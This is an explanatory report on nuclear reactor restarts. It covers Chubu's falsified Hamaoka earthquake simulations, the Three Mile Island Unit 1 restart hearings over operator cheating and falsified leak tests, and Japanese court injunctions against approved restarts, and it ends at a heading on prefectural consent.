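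On 14 September, a committee of outside lawyers set up by Chubu reported improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). It found that senior managers had pressed staff to restart the reactors as soon as possible, and that the company had failed to act properly on two internal reports of irregularities (The Straits Times, *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn*). Satoru Katsuno, then the company's president, knew in 2019 of a decision not to respond to an internal whistleblower, 日本時事新聞 reported. The committee did not conclude that he had readily approved the decision, but thought he should have been more careful.

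Katsuno, by then chairman, and the current president announced their resignations that day. Chubu also said it would withdraw its two applications, and confirmed on 25 September that it had done so. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reported that, according to the NRA, no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of misconduct. Yamanaka had raised the possibility of refusing permission, but the withdrawal ended the review first.

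Chubu plans to reapply after reorganising, and the new review would start from the beginning. The lost time may shorten the reactors' working lives. Japan now lets owners run a reactor beyond 60 years to make up for time spent in NRA reviews, but not for a halt that was the owner's fault. Reactor No. 3 is 39 years old and No. 4 is 33, according to 日本時事新聞.

The scandal also ended a lawsuit against the plant. In 2011, 31 people, including local residents, asked the Shizuoka District Court to prohibit the operation of reactors No. 3, No. 4 and No. 5. According to Jiji Press' *Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal*, the court rejected the suit on 27 October 2026 because the NRA was now unlikely to approve a restart, so the case had lost its purpose. After 15 years, the court had not ruled on whether the plant was safe. The plaintiffs have what they wanted for now, but they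 may have to sue again if Chubu reapplies.

### Why Hamaoka had to start again

KHNP could replace the suspect cables. The NSSC then had fresh evidence about the new cables, so the forged report on the old ones no longer mattered much. The rest of the reactor's design was unaffected because the new cables did the same job.

At Hamaoka, by contrast, nearly all the engineering in the application depends on the earthquake estimate, so a higher estimate would mean redoing much of it.

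Simulations may be easier to replace than cables, and most of Chubu's application might survive if the company reran all 225 cases honestly, perhaps with an NRA inspector watching. The NRA would still have to trust Chubu's descriptions of the faults and the ground beneath the plant, which the simulations depend on. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*, an official of the NRA's secretariat said that the application "can't be trusted" and that nobody knew how long it would take to restore that trust. With so few records, the agency can't easily tell which parts of the application are honest.

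It also mattered who had committed the fraud. In South Korea the forgeries came mainly from suppliers and a testing firm, whereas at Hamaoka the applicant deceived the regulator directly. This distinction is imperfect, since prosecutors also indicted a former head of KHNP. Investigators' ability to trace each forged document to particular parts helped KHNP more than the distinction did.

Unreliable data doesn't always end a Japanese restart application. The NRA suspended its review of Tsuruga 2 for two years over documentation problems and later resumed it, according to S&P Global (2024). It then refused the restart because of the fault beneath the reactor. The manipulation at Hamaoka was far more extensive, and staff kept hiding it during the investigation. Starting that application over seems justified, even though some of Chubu's work is probably sound.

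### Checks that might have caught the forgeries

Independent retesting would have caught the bad cables, as the tests at Shin-Kori 3 and 4 later showed. It might have missed the forgeries of 2012, because a sound fuse with a forged certificate passes a test. Retesting also has to measure the right property. In 2025 KHNP discovered that a quarter of the bearings in its highest safety grade were counterfeit, according to Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*. Its inspections had checked properties such as size and material, and it found the fakes only when equipment ran at abnormal temperatures.

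For Hamaoka, the equivalent of a retest is to have someone else run the simulations. A single reported result below the average of those simulations could be chance. But if each honest result had an even chance of falling below that average, the probability of 20 independent results all doing so would be less than one in a million.

An audit of raw data would have exposed the cable forgery quickly, because the Canadian laboratory's original results showed the failure. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked Chubu's supporting data and how the company produced it. That check would have worked only if the NRA had asked for every wave, including those Chubu discarded, and if Chubu had kept them. It would be simpler for the NRA to choose the seed, the number that starts the random simulation, and accept only the batch that seed produces. Chubu's staff could then neither rerun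 the batch nor choose which waves went into it.

Whistleblowers exposed both the cable fraud and the Hamaoka fraud after official checks had failed. At Chubu, internal warnings had no effect, and only the report to the NRA led to action. But the agency was slow to secure the evidence. If inspectors had copied Chubu's files before beginning interviews in May 2025, overwriting the data would have achieved little.

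The cable manufacturer used an outside testing firm, but the two colluded, so separating the tester from the supplier is not enough to prevent fraud. It would have helped more if the Canadian laboratory had sent its results directly to KHNP or the NSSC. Since 2015, South Korea has instead required testers of safety equipment to obtain accreditation and undergo yearly inspections. Cho and Shim report that these inspections found 262 breaches from 2016 to 2019, mostly of the testers' own quality procedures, and that a full check in 2017 found no fabricated reports of this kind. The scheme still lets manufacturers test their own equipment. By August 2020, only two organisations were accredited for tests that simulate a large loss of cooling water, so a buyer that distrusted one had only one alternative.

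Sanctions don't detect falsification, though they may deter people who expect to be caught. The prison sentences in South Korea were severe, but the suppliers' financial liability was small. KHNP sued for about 400 billion won over the cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4. According to Baek's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, the courts accepted about 100 billion won of damage but awarded only 13.5 billion, because the contracts limited liability to their total value even for deliberate fraud. Chubu has lost more than a decade of review work, a much heavier penalty, but its staff had manipulated data for about 13 years before the NRA heard of it. During that time, they were probably more concerned about pressure from their managers to finish the review than about the risk of being caught.

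## Hearings before restart at Three Mile Island Unit 1

Falsified records also complicated the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1, a Pennsylvania reactor that had not had an accident itself. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, shut it down for refuelling on 15 February 1979. On 28 March the neighbouring reactor, Unit 2, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Unit 1 did not restart until October 1985, more than six and a half years after it was shut down.

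The NRC required a public hearing before Unit 1 could restart, and opponents could cross-examine the company's witnesses at the hearing. At Davis-Besse, a panel of NRC staff later drew up the restart list.

### The orders of 1979

On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut because the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could run without endangering the public. A company can normally contest such an order at a hearing before it takes effect, but the NRC decided that public safety required this order to take effect before the hearing.

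The NRC explained why on 9 August, in its *Order and Notice of Hearing*. Both reactors used a Babcock & Wilcox design that reacted unusually sharply to some faults. Their steam generators held relatively little water, and a relief valve opened before the reactor shut itself down. If the valve stuck open, it could make the fault worse. The design therefore demanded a lot of the operators, and the operators at Unit 2 had made serious errors.

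The NRC let other companies operate their reactors of this design after changes to equipment and procedures, and it allowed Rancho Seco in California to restart before any hearing. Unit 1 had additional problems. It stood next to a wrecked reactor, the clean-up there might interfere with it, its emergency plans were deficient, and the NRC doubted its operator's management.

The NRC appointed a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists and gave it two questions. The first was whether a list of short-term actions was "necessary and sufficient" for safe operation and should be completed before a restart. The second was whether a list of long-term actions was necessary and sufficient for safety in the long term. The company had to show reasonable progress on the long-term actions before restarting, but it did not have to finish them.

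The short-term list included a more reliable emergency water supply for the steam generators, an automatic shutdown when the main supply failed, and better emergency plans. The company also had to retrain and re-examine every control-room operator, and show that it had the managers and money to run Unit 1 safely while cleaning up Unit 2. The board had to decide whether the list was necessary and sufficient, so the company could argue that an item was pointless and its opponents that something was missing.

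The NRC's tentative schedule allowed 60 days for the hearings and 335 days in all before the board's decision. The board held 155 days of hearings with 13 parties, and by May 1985 it still had one issue to decide.

### Plant design, emergency plans and the reactor next door

The board ruled on the physical questions in December 1981 and supported a restart once the company corrected various deficiencies. To separate the two reactors, for example, the company had to isolate their ventilation and the pipes for radioactive liquid. Its monitors also had to show which reactor a release came from. The board added four conditions on separation, and nobody appealed.

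Pennsylvania's government later argued that equipment at Unit 2 was deteriorating and could threaten Unit 1. The five commissioners who head the NRC replied that the two plants were almost completely separate and that they would shut Unit 1 down again if Unit 2 became dangerous.

On emergency planning, the board heard evidence about whether volunteers would stay at their posts in an accident and how farmers would protect their livestock. The commissioners settled the last emergency-planning dispute in September 1983. They settled most of the design questions in July 1984, but asked the staff to check whether some electrical equipment could withstand radiation.

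### Whether fear counted as harm

In August 1979 the NRC had not yet decided whether the hearing could consider the distress of people living nearby. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that restarting the reactor would damage neighbours' mental health and their communities. The NRC declined to hear evidence on this, and the group sued.

In 1982 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the residents, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act required the NRC to assess the restart's effects on psychological health. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The Court accepted that the Act could cover psychological harm, but only if the harm was closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of another accident, and the Court held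 that a risk is not such a change.

That ruling concerned one statute, and the court didn't deny that the distress was real. People can suffer from living beside a reactor they fear even if it never has an accident. But fear would be hard to use as a restart criterion, because a company can't repair it, and people may stay afraid of a reactor that has become safe.

In May 1982, most voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart in a non-binding referendum. The commissioners said they had considered the result, but that Congress had told them to base their decision on safety.

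### How management became the longest dispute

In March 1980 the NRC told the board how to judge the company's management. The board had to examine whether the company had enough qualified staff and a suitable organisation, and what its conduct during the accident revealed about its management. It also had to compare the plant's record of rule violations with the rest of the industry's.

In August 1981, the board first supported a restart, with ten conditions on management. Shortly before that decision, NRC staff reported that they were investigating two senior operators for cheating in the NRC's licence examinations. The board reopened the hearing in October and appointed a special master to take evidence on its behalf. In July 1982 it again supported a restart, but required two years of outside audits of the training programme, unannounced internal checks, and routine reviews of examination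 answers for signs of cheating.

The cheating affected the restart directly because re-examining the operators was one of the short-term actions. If operators had copied their answers, their marks were not evidence that the retraining had worked.

The more serious misconduct had happened at Unit 2 before the accident. Operators had to test regularly for leaks from the reactor's cooling system. If unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute and they couldn't reduce it, they had to shut the reactor down. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, said he and his colleagues had repeated the test until they got an acceptable figure and thrown away the bad results. They had also added water or hydrogen to distort the measurement.

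Hartman told NRC staff about this in May 1979. According to a dissenting judge in the later court case, the NRC and the company began investigating only after he repeated it on television in March 1980. The NRC stopped a month later because the Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation, and NRC staff discouraged the parties from raising the matter at the hearing. The board approved the company's management in 1981, subject to the outcome of the criminal investigation.

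Hartman's account resurfaced when he testified in a lawsuit that General Public Utilities (GPU), Metropolitan Edison's parent company, had brought against Babcock & Wilcox over the accident. Documents from that lawsuit also raised doubts about what the company had told the NRC after the accident. In April 1983 NRC staff began to reconsider their support for the management. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the leak tests and did not contest six others.

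By then GPU Nuclear, a new GPU subsidiary, had taken over the plant. Of its 435 key staff, 235 had joined GPU since the accident, and another 100 had worked elsewhere in the group. It had 55 people working on training, compared with seven before the accident. In June 1983 it agreed to keep Unit 2's former operators out of Unit 1's control room, except for Michael Ross, Unit 1's manager of operations.

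In July 1984 the staff admitted they would probably have found Metropolitan Edison unfit during the original hearing if they had known of its pattern of conduct. They accepted GPU Nuclear because of its new managers and the changes it had made.

### Three levels of decision

The licensing board's decisions went first to an appeal board within the NRC and then to the commissioners. The commissioners separately reviewed whether the reactor had to stay shut during the appeals. They believed the law required them to lift an emergency shutdown once the company had resolved the concerns behind it, even if some appeals were unfinished.

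The appeal board wanted more hearings. In August 1983 it ordered one on the falsified leak tests at Unit 2. In May 1984, in a decision known as ALAB-772, it found three more gaps in the evidence:

- Outside experts had praised the training programme before the cheating came to light, and the licensing board had not asked whether they still held that view.
- Leak tests at Unit 1 might also have been improper.
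- In May 1979 GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had sent a congressman a telegram about a sudden rise in pressure on the first day of the accident, which was a sign of damage to the core. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had understood it that way at the time, or had withheld information. The licensing board had not properly investigated whether this was true.

The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) of 25 February, known as CLI-85-2, denied hearings on the leak tests at either reactor. The commissioners let the licensing board rule on the training and the telegram because it had already heard the evidence. For new information, they applied the NRC's usual test for reopening a hearing, which required a timely request, an issue significant for safety, and evidence that could change the result.

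The commissioners decided that the falsification at Unit 2 no longer affected safety at Unit 1 because the people probably responsible did not work there. To keep it that way, they barred Unit 2's former operators and several of its managers from responsible jobs at Unit 1 unless the commission approved. Ross was again an exception, because NRC investigators had cleared him. The commissioners also opened a separate proceeding on the people who might have taken part in the falsification.

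At Unit 1, the staff had found 38 improper leak tests out of 645. Only three of them would have shown excessive leakage if operators had done them correctly, so the commissioners saw little motive for falsification.

### The vote to restart

On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to let Unit 1 restart, and gave their reasons in a second NRC *Memorandum and Order* (1985). By then the licensing board had approved the training programme, and only the question of Dieckamp's telegram remained before it. The commissioners saw no need to wait for the board's decision, because Dieckamp had no day-to-day responsibility for the reactor. They added that they would not shut the plant even if the board found that he had done wrong. If so, waiting could not have made the plant safer.

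The larger disagreement was about what makes a company trustworthy. The commissioners defined a company's integrity by its candour, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They agreed that a pattern of misconduct mattered more than an isolated act, but also gave weight to what the company had done to correct it. In their view, GPU Nuclear had replaced the people and procedures that had failed.

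The dissenter, James Asselstine, thought the problem lay in the company as a whole. He accused his colleagues of judging each incident separately and treating the transfer of a few employees as the solution. Nobody had publicly established who took part in the leak-test falsification or how far up the company responsibility went, so he didn't see how his colleagues could know that the right people had been transferred.

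Asselstine also pointed to conduct under the new management. The Department of Labor had upheld a complaint that an engineer, Richard Parks, suffered retaliation for reporting safety violations during the clean-up of Unit 2. GPU Nuclear had taken almost a year to show that its electrical equipment would work after a serious accident, and NRC staff called it the most difficult company they had dealt with on that subject.

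He wanted further hearings, inspectors on site around the clock for at least a year, and a limit of 25% power for at least six months. NRC staff had once proposed a similar limit. Such a limit would have given operators more time to respond to a fault, but it could not have shown whether they would report a bad test result honestly. The majority rejected the limit as a response to doubts about integrity, but required GPU Nuclear to raise the power in steps, with hold points, because the reactor had been idle for six years.

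Frederick Bernthal voted for the restart because he considered the plant safe, but he too would have held more hearings, mainly to earn public confidence. He also noted that the same management ran another GPU reactor, Oyster Creek, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to shut it. If the managers were too dishonest to run one reactor, it was hard to explain why they could run another. The cheating and the clean-up, which were specific to Three Mile Island, might have justified treating the two plants differently, but a general lack of integrity would have affected both.

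### The right to another hearing

The commissioners delayed the restart until June to give opponents time to go to court. Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a local group called Three Mile Island Alert, and residents Norman and Marjorie Aamodt asked the Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to overturn the decision. The court put the restart on hold while it considered the case.

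Their main argument depended on whether the restart amended the reactor's licence. Under section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, people affected by a licence amendment can demand a hearing. If the NRC was only lifting a suspension, that section gave them no such right.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Comments on TMI-1 Restart Immediate Effectiveness* (1984) had already argued for a licence amendment, on the grounds that nobody at the NRC had proposed running Unit 1 under its old licence and every favourable board decision depended on new conditions. The group also argued that the NRC had promised in 1979 to base a restart on favourable decisions by its boards, and that the parties had prepared their cases on that understanding.

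The court ruled two to one against the opponents. Stapleton (1985), in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc*, wrote for the majority that the restart order gave the company no more authority than it had on 1 July 1979, the day before the shutdown order. The NRC could attach conditions to a restart while its enforcement case continued, without amending the licence. The majority also found the refusal to reopen the hearing reasonable. Judges generally defer to the NRC on such decisions, and the commissioners had examined the evidence and explained their conclusions.

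Judge Adams dissented. He thought the licence had plainly changed, because the NRC had imposed 155 conditions and a company that followed only its old licence would now violate them. He also thought the NRC had applied the wrong standard to the leak-test evidence, because the parties weren't trying to reopen a settled question. The board had postponed the question during the criminal investigation, and the commissioners then cancelled its review.

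Adams seems to have had the better argument on the leak tests. The test for reopening a hearing exists to stop parties from reviving an issue they have already had a chance to argue, but nobody had had a chance to argue this one. The majority answered that new staff had made the old falsification irrelevant to Unit 1's safety, and that proceedings have to end at some point. The full court voted 10 to 2 against rehearing the case, and Unit 1 restarted in October.

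### Where the time went

The main causes of delay overlapped, so their lengths cannot be added together.

| Cause | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Original hearing and decisions on management, design and emergency planning | August 1979 to December 1981 | 28 months |
| Cheating inquiry | October 1981 to July 1982 | 10 months |
| Corroded steam generators | 1981 to at least 1984 | 3 years |
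| Dispute over whether to hold a hearing on Unit 2's leak tests | August 1983 to February 1985 | 18 months |
| Further review of operator training | May 1984 to May 1985 | 11 months |
| Third Circuit case | May to October 1985 | 4 months |

It is difficult to blame the hearings for the whole delay, because damaged steam generators also kept Unit 1 from running. In 1981 a corrosive chemical contaminated the reactor's cooling water and badly damaged the generators. The commissioners decided in 1982 that the company had to resolve this before they would rule on a restart, and a licensing board did not approve operation with the repaired generators until 1984. For about three years, Unit 1 could not have run even if everyone had trusted its management. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on psychological harm probably caused no delay, because the Supreme Court reversed it while the generators still needed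 approval.

Other requirements took even longer. In April 1985, NRC staff confirmed that the emergency plans were ready. On 24 May, five days before the vote, they confirmed that the electrical equipment could withstand radiation. The arguments over misconduct after 1982 may therefore have added little to the length of the halt. But GPU Nuclear had less reason to finish this work quickly while it had no restart date, so the hearings may have slowed the work indirectly.

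The hearings account more clearly for the first two years. Under the original schedule, the board would have ruled in the summer of 1980. The required modifications might still have delayed the restart, but the reactor might also have been running before the corrosion occurred. The cost of the court case is easier to estimate. GPU Nuclear said each month of delay cost its customers $6.7 million, which comes to about $27 million for the four months.

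### Whether the hearings were worth the wait

The hearings were long, but much of the misconduct came to light in other ways. NRC staff reported the cheating, Hartman disclosed the false leak tests, and criminal investigators obtained the conviction. Many of the other allegations came from the lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox. As in the South Korean cable fraud and the Hamaoka case, insiders and outside investigators found misconduct that the ordinary safety review had missed.

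The hearings were more useful for making the company respond. After the cheating inquiry, the board could make better training a condition of the restart, and opponents of the restart helped shape many of the 155 conditions. Asselstine argued that the company improved its training only when the cheating threatened to delay the restart further. If he was right, keeping the reactor shut put effective pressure on the company, but the NRC gave up that pressure when it let the reactor run.

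The licensing board ruled in favour of a restart every time, but always with conditions, some of which corrected real weaknesses. Its rulings therefore gave only limited support to critics who thought the NRC was delaying a safe plant. Those critics had a stronger case by 1985, when most of the evidence still in dispute was about people who no longer worked at Unit 1.

The NRC could have dealt with the falsified leak tests much sooner. In 1980 it could have barred Unit 2's former operators from Unit 1 without first establishing who was guilty, and left the question of blame to a separate proceeding. That would not have answered Asselstine's question about why the company had tolerated the falsification. A public hearing on the company's culture might have, but the commissioners voted to restart the reactor without one.

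## Lawsuits against approved restarts in Japan

In Japan, residents can sue in several courts at once, and a single judge's order can keep a reactor shut after the NRA has approved its restart. Residents won seven rulings between 2014 and 2021. Other judges have since overturned six of them, and the seventh is apparently still under appeal. Opponents of the Three Mile Island restart, by comparison, had one main court case, which delayed the restart by four months.

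### Two ways to sue

Residents can ask a civil court to bar the utility from running the reactor, or sue the government to annul the NRA's permission (CNIC, *Court cases associated with nuclear facilities in Japan*).

The civil claim relies on personality rights, which in Japanese law protect a person's life and health. The plaintiffs must show a concrete danger that an accident at the specific reactor would harm them. In November 2025, a high court branch in Kanazawa rejected claims against five reactors because they were based only on "abstract risks of nuclear plants", according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Injunctions against Mihama, Takahama Nuclear Reactors* (2025).

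An ordinary civil suit can take many years, and a judgment against the utility normally has no effect until the appeals are over. Residents can instead ask for a provisional injunction, which binds the utility at once. A judge can grant one on preliminary evidence of danger and urgency. If the utility objects, the same court hears the matter again, and the utility can then appeal.

Plaintiffs in an annulment suit have to show that the NRA's assessment was unreasonable, but not that an accident is likely. They also need standing, meaning a strong enough personal stake in the decision. In March 2025 the Nagoya District Court gave standing to people living within 170 kilometres of Takahama 1 and 2, according to a Justice Ministry summary. The court assumed that an accident could force people in that area to evacuate. An annulment takes effect only once it is final.

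### The Ikata standard

Judges on both routes rely on a 1992 decision about the Ikata plant in western Japan, the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992). Judges should ask whether the government's safety assessment was unreasonable, instead of carrying out their own. A permission is illegal if the government relied on either of two things:

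- safety criteria that are unreasonable in the light of current science and technology
- a review containing errors or omissions "that cannot be overlooked"

Because the test uses current science, new research can undermine a permission that was sound when the government granted it.

The plaintiffs formally bear the burden of proof, but the government holds all the review documents, so it must first show that its criteria and review were reasonable. If it can't, the court presumes they were unreasonable. A regulator that can't explain its review can therefore lose even if the reactor is safe.

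Most judges have read this as an instruction to defer to the government. The Supreme Court reasoned that the law leaves the technical assessment to the government, acting on expert advice. In civil cases, judges who take this view ask whether the NRA's rules are reasonable and whether the reactor meets them. If so, they find no concrete danger. Other judges have read the words about current science and serious omissions as permission to examine the risk themselves.

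Parties to civil suits also dispute who bears the burden of proof, because the defendant is the utility rather than the regulator. According to a decision published by Courts in Japan, residents near the Mihama 3 reactor argued that the utility should have to prove its case first, as the government does under the Ikata standard, but lost their appeal.

### The rulings that residents won

The day counts below start at each court order and end at the decision that lifted it. They can exceed the operating time lost, because some of the reactors could not have run anyway.

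| Reactors | Order | Court and route | Overturned | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohi 3 and 4 | 21 May 2014 | Fukui District Court, ordinary civil suit | 4 July 2018 | 0 |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | 14 April 2015 | Fukui District Court, provisional injunction | 24 December 2015 | 254 |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | 9 March 2016 | Otsu District Court, provisional injunction | 28 March 2017 | 384 |
| Ikata 3 | 13 December 2017 | Hiroshima High Court, provisional injunction | 25 September 2018 | 286 |
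| Ikata 3 | 17 January 2020 | Hiroshima High Court, provisional injunction | 18 March 2021 | 426 |
| Ohi 3 and 4 | 4 December 2020 | Osaka District Court, annulment | 28 May 2026 | 0 |
| Tokai 2 | 18 March 2021 | Mito District Court, ordinary civil suit | no appeal ruling known | 0 |

Judge Hideaki Higuchi presided over both Fukui cases. He noted that earthquakes had exceeded the design estimates at Japanese plants five times in less than ten years, and saw no good reason to trust the new estimates. *Japan court blocks restarting of two nuclear reactors* (2015) reported that the NRA had found Takahama 3 and 4 met its tougher standards, but Higuchi thought the standards were too lax. *Japan court upholds nuclear power plant injunction* (2015) reported that his court refused to suspend the Takahama order in May 2015. Other judges on the court lifted the order in December.

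JAIF complained that Higuchi had called no nuclear experts as witnesses and had decided the Ohi suit in 15 months, when such cases usually take at least five years. It also accused him of refusing to accept even a "one-in-10,000" chance of danger. The Japanese idiom behind that phrase, 万が一, means "by any chance". The Supreme Court had used it in 1992, when it wrote that safety reviews exist so that a disaster "will not take place by any chance". The Supreme Court was describing the purpose of the government's review, but Higuchi made it a test for judges to apply themselves.

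The Otsu order was more disruptive because Takahama 3 was already running. Takahama 4 had shut down automatically after an electrical fault a few days earlier. Just over two dozen people in Shiga, the neighboring prefecture where Otsu is located, had brought the case, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Who is Qualified to Determine Nuclear Plant Safety?* The judges questioned the earthquake calculations and the backup power supply, and thought Kansai Electric had not explained them well enough. They also worried that the NRA had written its rules while the causes of the Fukushima accident were still being investigated. The Osaka High Court lifted the order a year later.

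The dispute at Ikata mainly concerned Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres from the plant that last erupted catastrophically about 90,000 years ago. In 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped the reactor because nobody had ruled out another eruption on that scale, JAIF reported. The court lifted the order nine months later, then issued a second one in 2020. *Ikata-3 Injunction ‘Regrettable’, Says Industry Group President* (Dalton, 2020) reports that the court this time found the utility's preparations for an eruption inadequate. When the court lifted the second order in 2021, the presiding judge said that current science did not show an eruption to be especially likely, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

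These judges disagreed more about what to do when science can't give an answer than about volcanoes. If such an eruption happened once every 90,000 years, the chance of one in 20 years of operation would be about 1 in 4,500. This estimate is crude because it uses a single interval between eruptions. A volcanologist could improve it, but has no special authority to decide whether residents should have to accept the risk.

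The Osaka annulment concerned how the NRA had applied its own guide. Engineers estimate an earthquake's size with a formula, based on past earthquakes, that gives the average for a fault of a given size. Real earthquakes vary around that average, and a clause in the guide required reviewers to consider this variation. The district court found that the NRA had never examined whether to add a margin to the average, and called this a serious omission. The NRA deleted the clause in June 2022, while the appeal was pending.

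The Osaka High Court restored the permission in May 2026. According to Jiji Press, it held that the clause did not require reviewers to consider adding a margin, and that Kansai Electric had already allowed for variation by choosing cautious values for its calculation. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the court agreed larger-than-average earthquakes had to be considered but thought the company's estimate was cautious enough. That may be correct, but the district court had looked for a different justification, and cautious inputs can make up for a missing margin only if they raise the estimate by enough.

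The Mito court found no serious fault in the NRA's review of Tokai 2. It ruled against the plant because more than 900,000 people live within 30 kilometres and most of the local governments had no adequate evacuation plan. The NRA's conformity review doesn't cover evacuation plans.

### What the orders cost

The 2015 Takahama order probably caused little delay. According to the World Nuclear Association, the NRA did not finish approving the safety programme until October of that year, so the order could have held up the restart by three months at most.

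The Otsu order was far more expensive. The Institute of Energy Economics estimated in 2016 that losing one gigawatt of nuclear capacity for a year would add 60 billion yen to fuel costs in a region with an annual demand of 100 terawatt-hours. The two Takahama reactors have a combined capacity of about 1.7 gigawatts, so a 384-day shutdown would cost roughly 100 billion yen. That is an overestimate, because both reactors would have stopped for inspections during that time.

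Ikata 3 was already shut for an inspection when the court issued its first order, and the utility had planned to restart it in January 2018. JAIF reported that running the reactor improved the utility's earnings by 3.5 billion yen a month, which comes to about 28 billion yen for the eight months lost.

The downtime caused by the second Ikata order is harder to calculate. The reactor was shut for checks in December 2019 and restarted in December 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The restart came nine months after the court lifted the order. The NRA had approved the reactor's construction plan in March 2016, so the five-year deadline for its anti-terrorism facility also expired in March 2021. The order therefore caused only part of the two-year outage.

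The three rulings that never took effect did not stop any reactor. Ohi 3 and 4 returned to commercial operation in 2018, before the high court overturned Higuchi's judgment against them. Tokai 2 is still idle, but its owner has not finished the safety work. After finding defects in the seawall's foundations, the owner postponed completion from December 2026 to February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

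### The record since 2021

Residents had filed dozens of lawsuits and injunction requests by the end of 2017, according to NS Energy. The table counts their victories from May 2014 to November 2026.

| Route | Won | Overturned | Apparently still under appeal | Upheld on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional injunction | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary civil suit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Annulment suit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
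| Total | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In three of the six reversals, the court that had issued the injunction lifted it after an objection. A higher court overturned the other three injunctions. No injunction appears to be keeping an approved reactor shut now.

Residents had also lost cases before Fukushima. A court ordered Shika 2 to shut down in 2006, but a high court reversed the order three years later and found that the reactor posed no "real danger" to residents (World Nuclear News, *High court overturns Shika 2 shutdown order*). In 2000 the Matsuyama District Court did not close the reactor at Ikata, even though it decided that the government had assessed a nearby fault badly (The Japan Times, 2000).

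The recent decisions follow much the same reasoning. In January 2026 the Fukuoka High Court ruled on both routes at once for Genkai 3 and 4. About 300 residents wanted a different formula for estimating the size of earthquakes. The presiding judge said that changing the formula could alter the standard methodology, and found the utility's method "not unreasonable", Jiji Press reported. The residents' challenge to the NRA's review faced almost the same test in practice, and he found no serious error in the review.

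The next month, a court in Iwakuni dismissed a claim by 162 people against Ikata 3, after courts in Oita, Hiroshima and Matsuyama had rejected similar claims, according to Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor*. In July, the Kyoto District Court ruled against about 3,400 people who had challenged the foundations and evacuation plans at Ohi, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant*.

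### Whether judges should second-guess the NRA

The legal scholar and former judge Hiroshi Segi wants the courts to act as the "final fail-safe". In Meiji University's *Courts follow the judgment framework established before the Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2016), he argues that judges should abandon their deferential pre-2011 approach because the Fukushima accident destroyed the myth of safety. He also reports that the Supreme Court's administrative office told judges in 1988 that they need only check whether a nuclear decision was rational, and he thinks this advice still influences them. It may, but the 1992 judgment contains much the same idea, and lower courts would probably follow that judgment without any pressure.

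Lawyers for residents near Ikata make a similar complaint about recent rulings. One of them, Nakagawa (2026), writes that only about two of the 484 pages in a judgment against their clients dealt with the Fukushima accident, and accuses the judges of copying the NRA's account of how safe a reactor must be. The newspaper 山陰中央新報 saw signs of a new safety myth in the 2026 Ohi decision, while another newspaper, 世界日報, praised the decision for respecting expertise.

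One argument for deferring to the NRA is that three judges with no training in seismology are unlikely to choose between two earthquake formulas better than its reviewers can. Another is that deference would make rulings more consistent. Japan Press Weekly (2017) reported that residents had by then asked four district courts to stop Ikata 3, and that a judge in Hiroshima said the standard of review should not differ from one court to another. A single injunction would stop the reactor, so the utility had to win every case. If each of the four courts independently had a 10% chance of granting an injunction, the chance of at least one would be 34%.

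That argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because residents have not won since March 2021 and approvals have therefore become much more stable. The instability also came from provisional injunctions. Japan could reduce it by sending all injunction requests about one reactor to the same court, without asking judges to defer more.

The reversals don't prove that the original judges misjudged the danger. Most of the later judges asked whether the NRA had been reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether the reactor was safe. The lack of an accident since the restarts is also weak evidence that the original judges were wrong. Even if each reactor had a one-in-1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of having none in 100 reactor-years would be about 90%.

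But the courts haven't been a reliable safeguard against hidden problems. The Hamaoka suit lasted 15 years without a ruling on the plant's safety, and an outside tip to the NRA led to the discovery of the falsified data. Judges mostly see the evidence the parties give them, so they are poorly placed to find a fraud the regulator has missed.

Courts are better placed to check whether the NRA followed its own rules, as the Osaka District Court tried to do. They can also consider dangers outside the NRA's review, most clearly evacuation. The NRA had not assessed the evacuation plans, so the Mito judges were not replacing an expert assessment with their own. Other courts have been more patient. In March 2026 the Toyama District Court dismissed a suit by shareholders seeking to stop the restart of the Shika plant. According to Jiji Press, the presiding judge accepted that the 2024 Noto earthquake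 had raised doubts about whether the evacuation plan would work, but he would not assume that the plan would still be inadequate by the time the reactors could restart.

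## Consent of the host prefecture

A Japanese utility that has satisfied the NRA and won in court still has to wait for the governor of the host prefecture to consent. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Niigata's governor consented almost eight years after the NRA had accepted the basic design of reactors No. 6 and No. 7. Much of the argument in Niigata was about evacuation, which the NRA's conformity review does not cover.

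### Where the governor's power comes from

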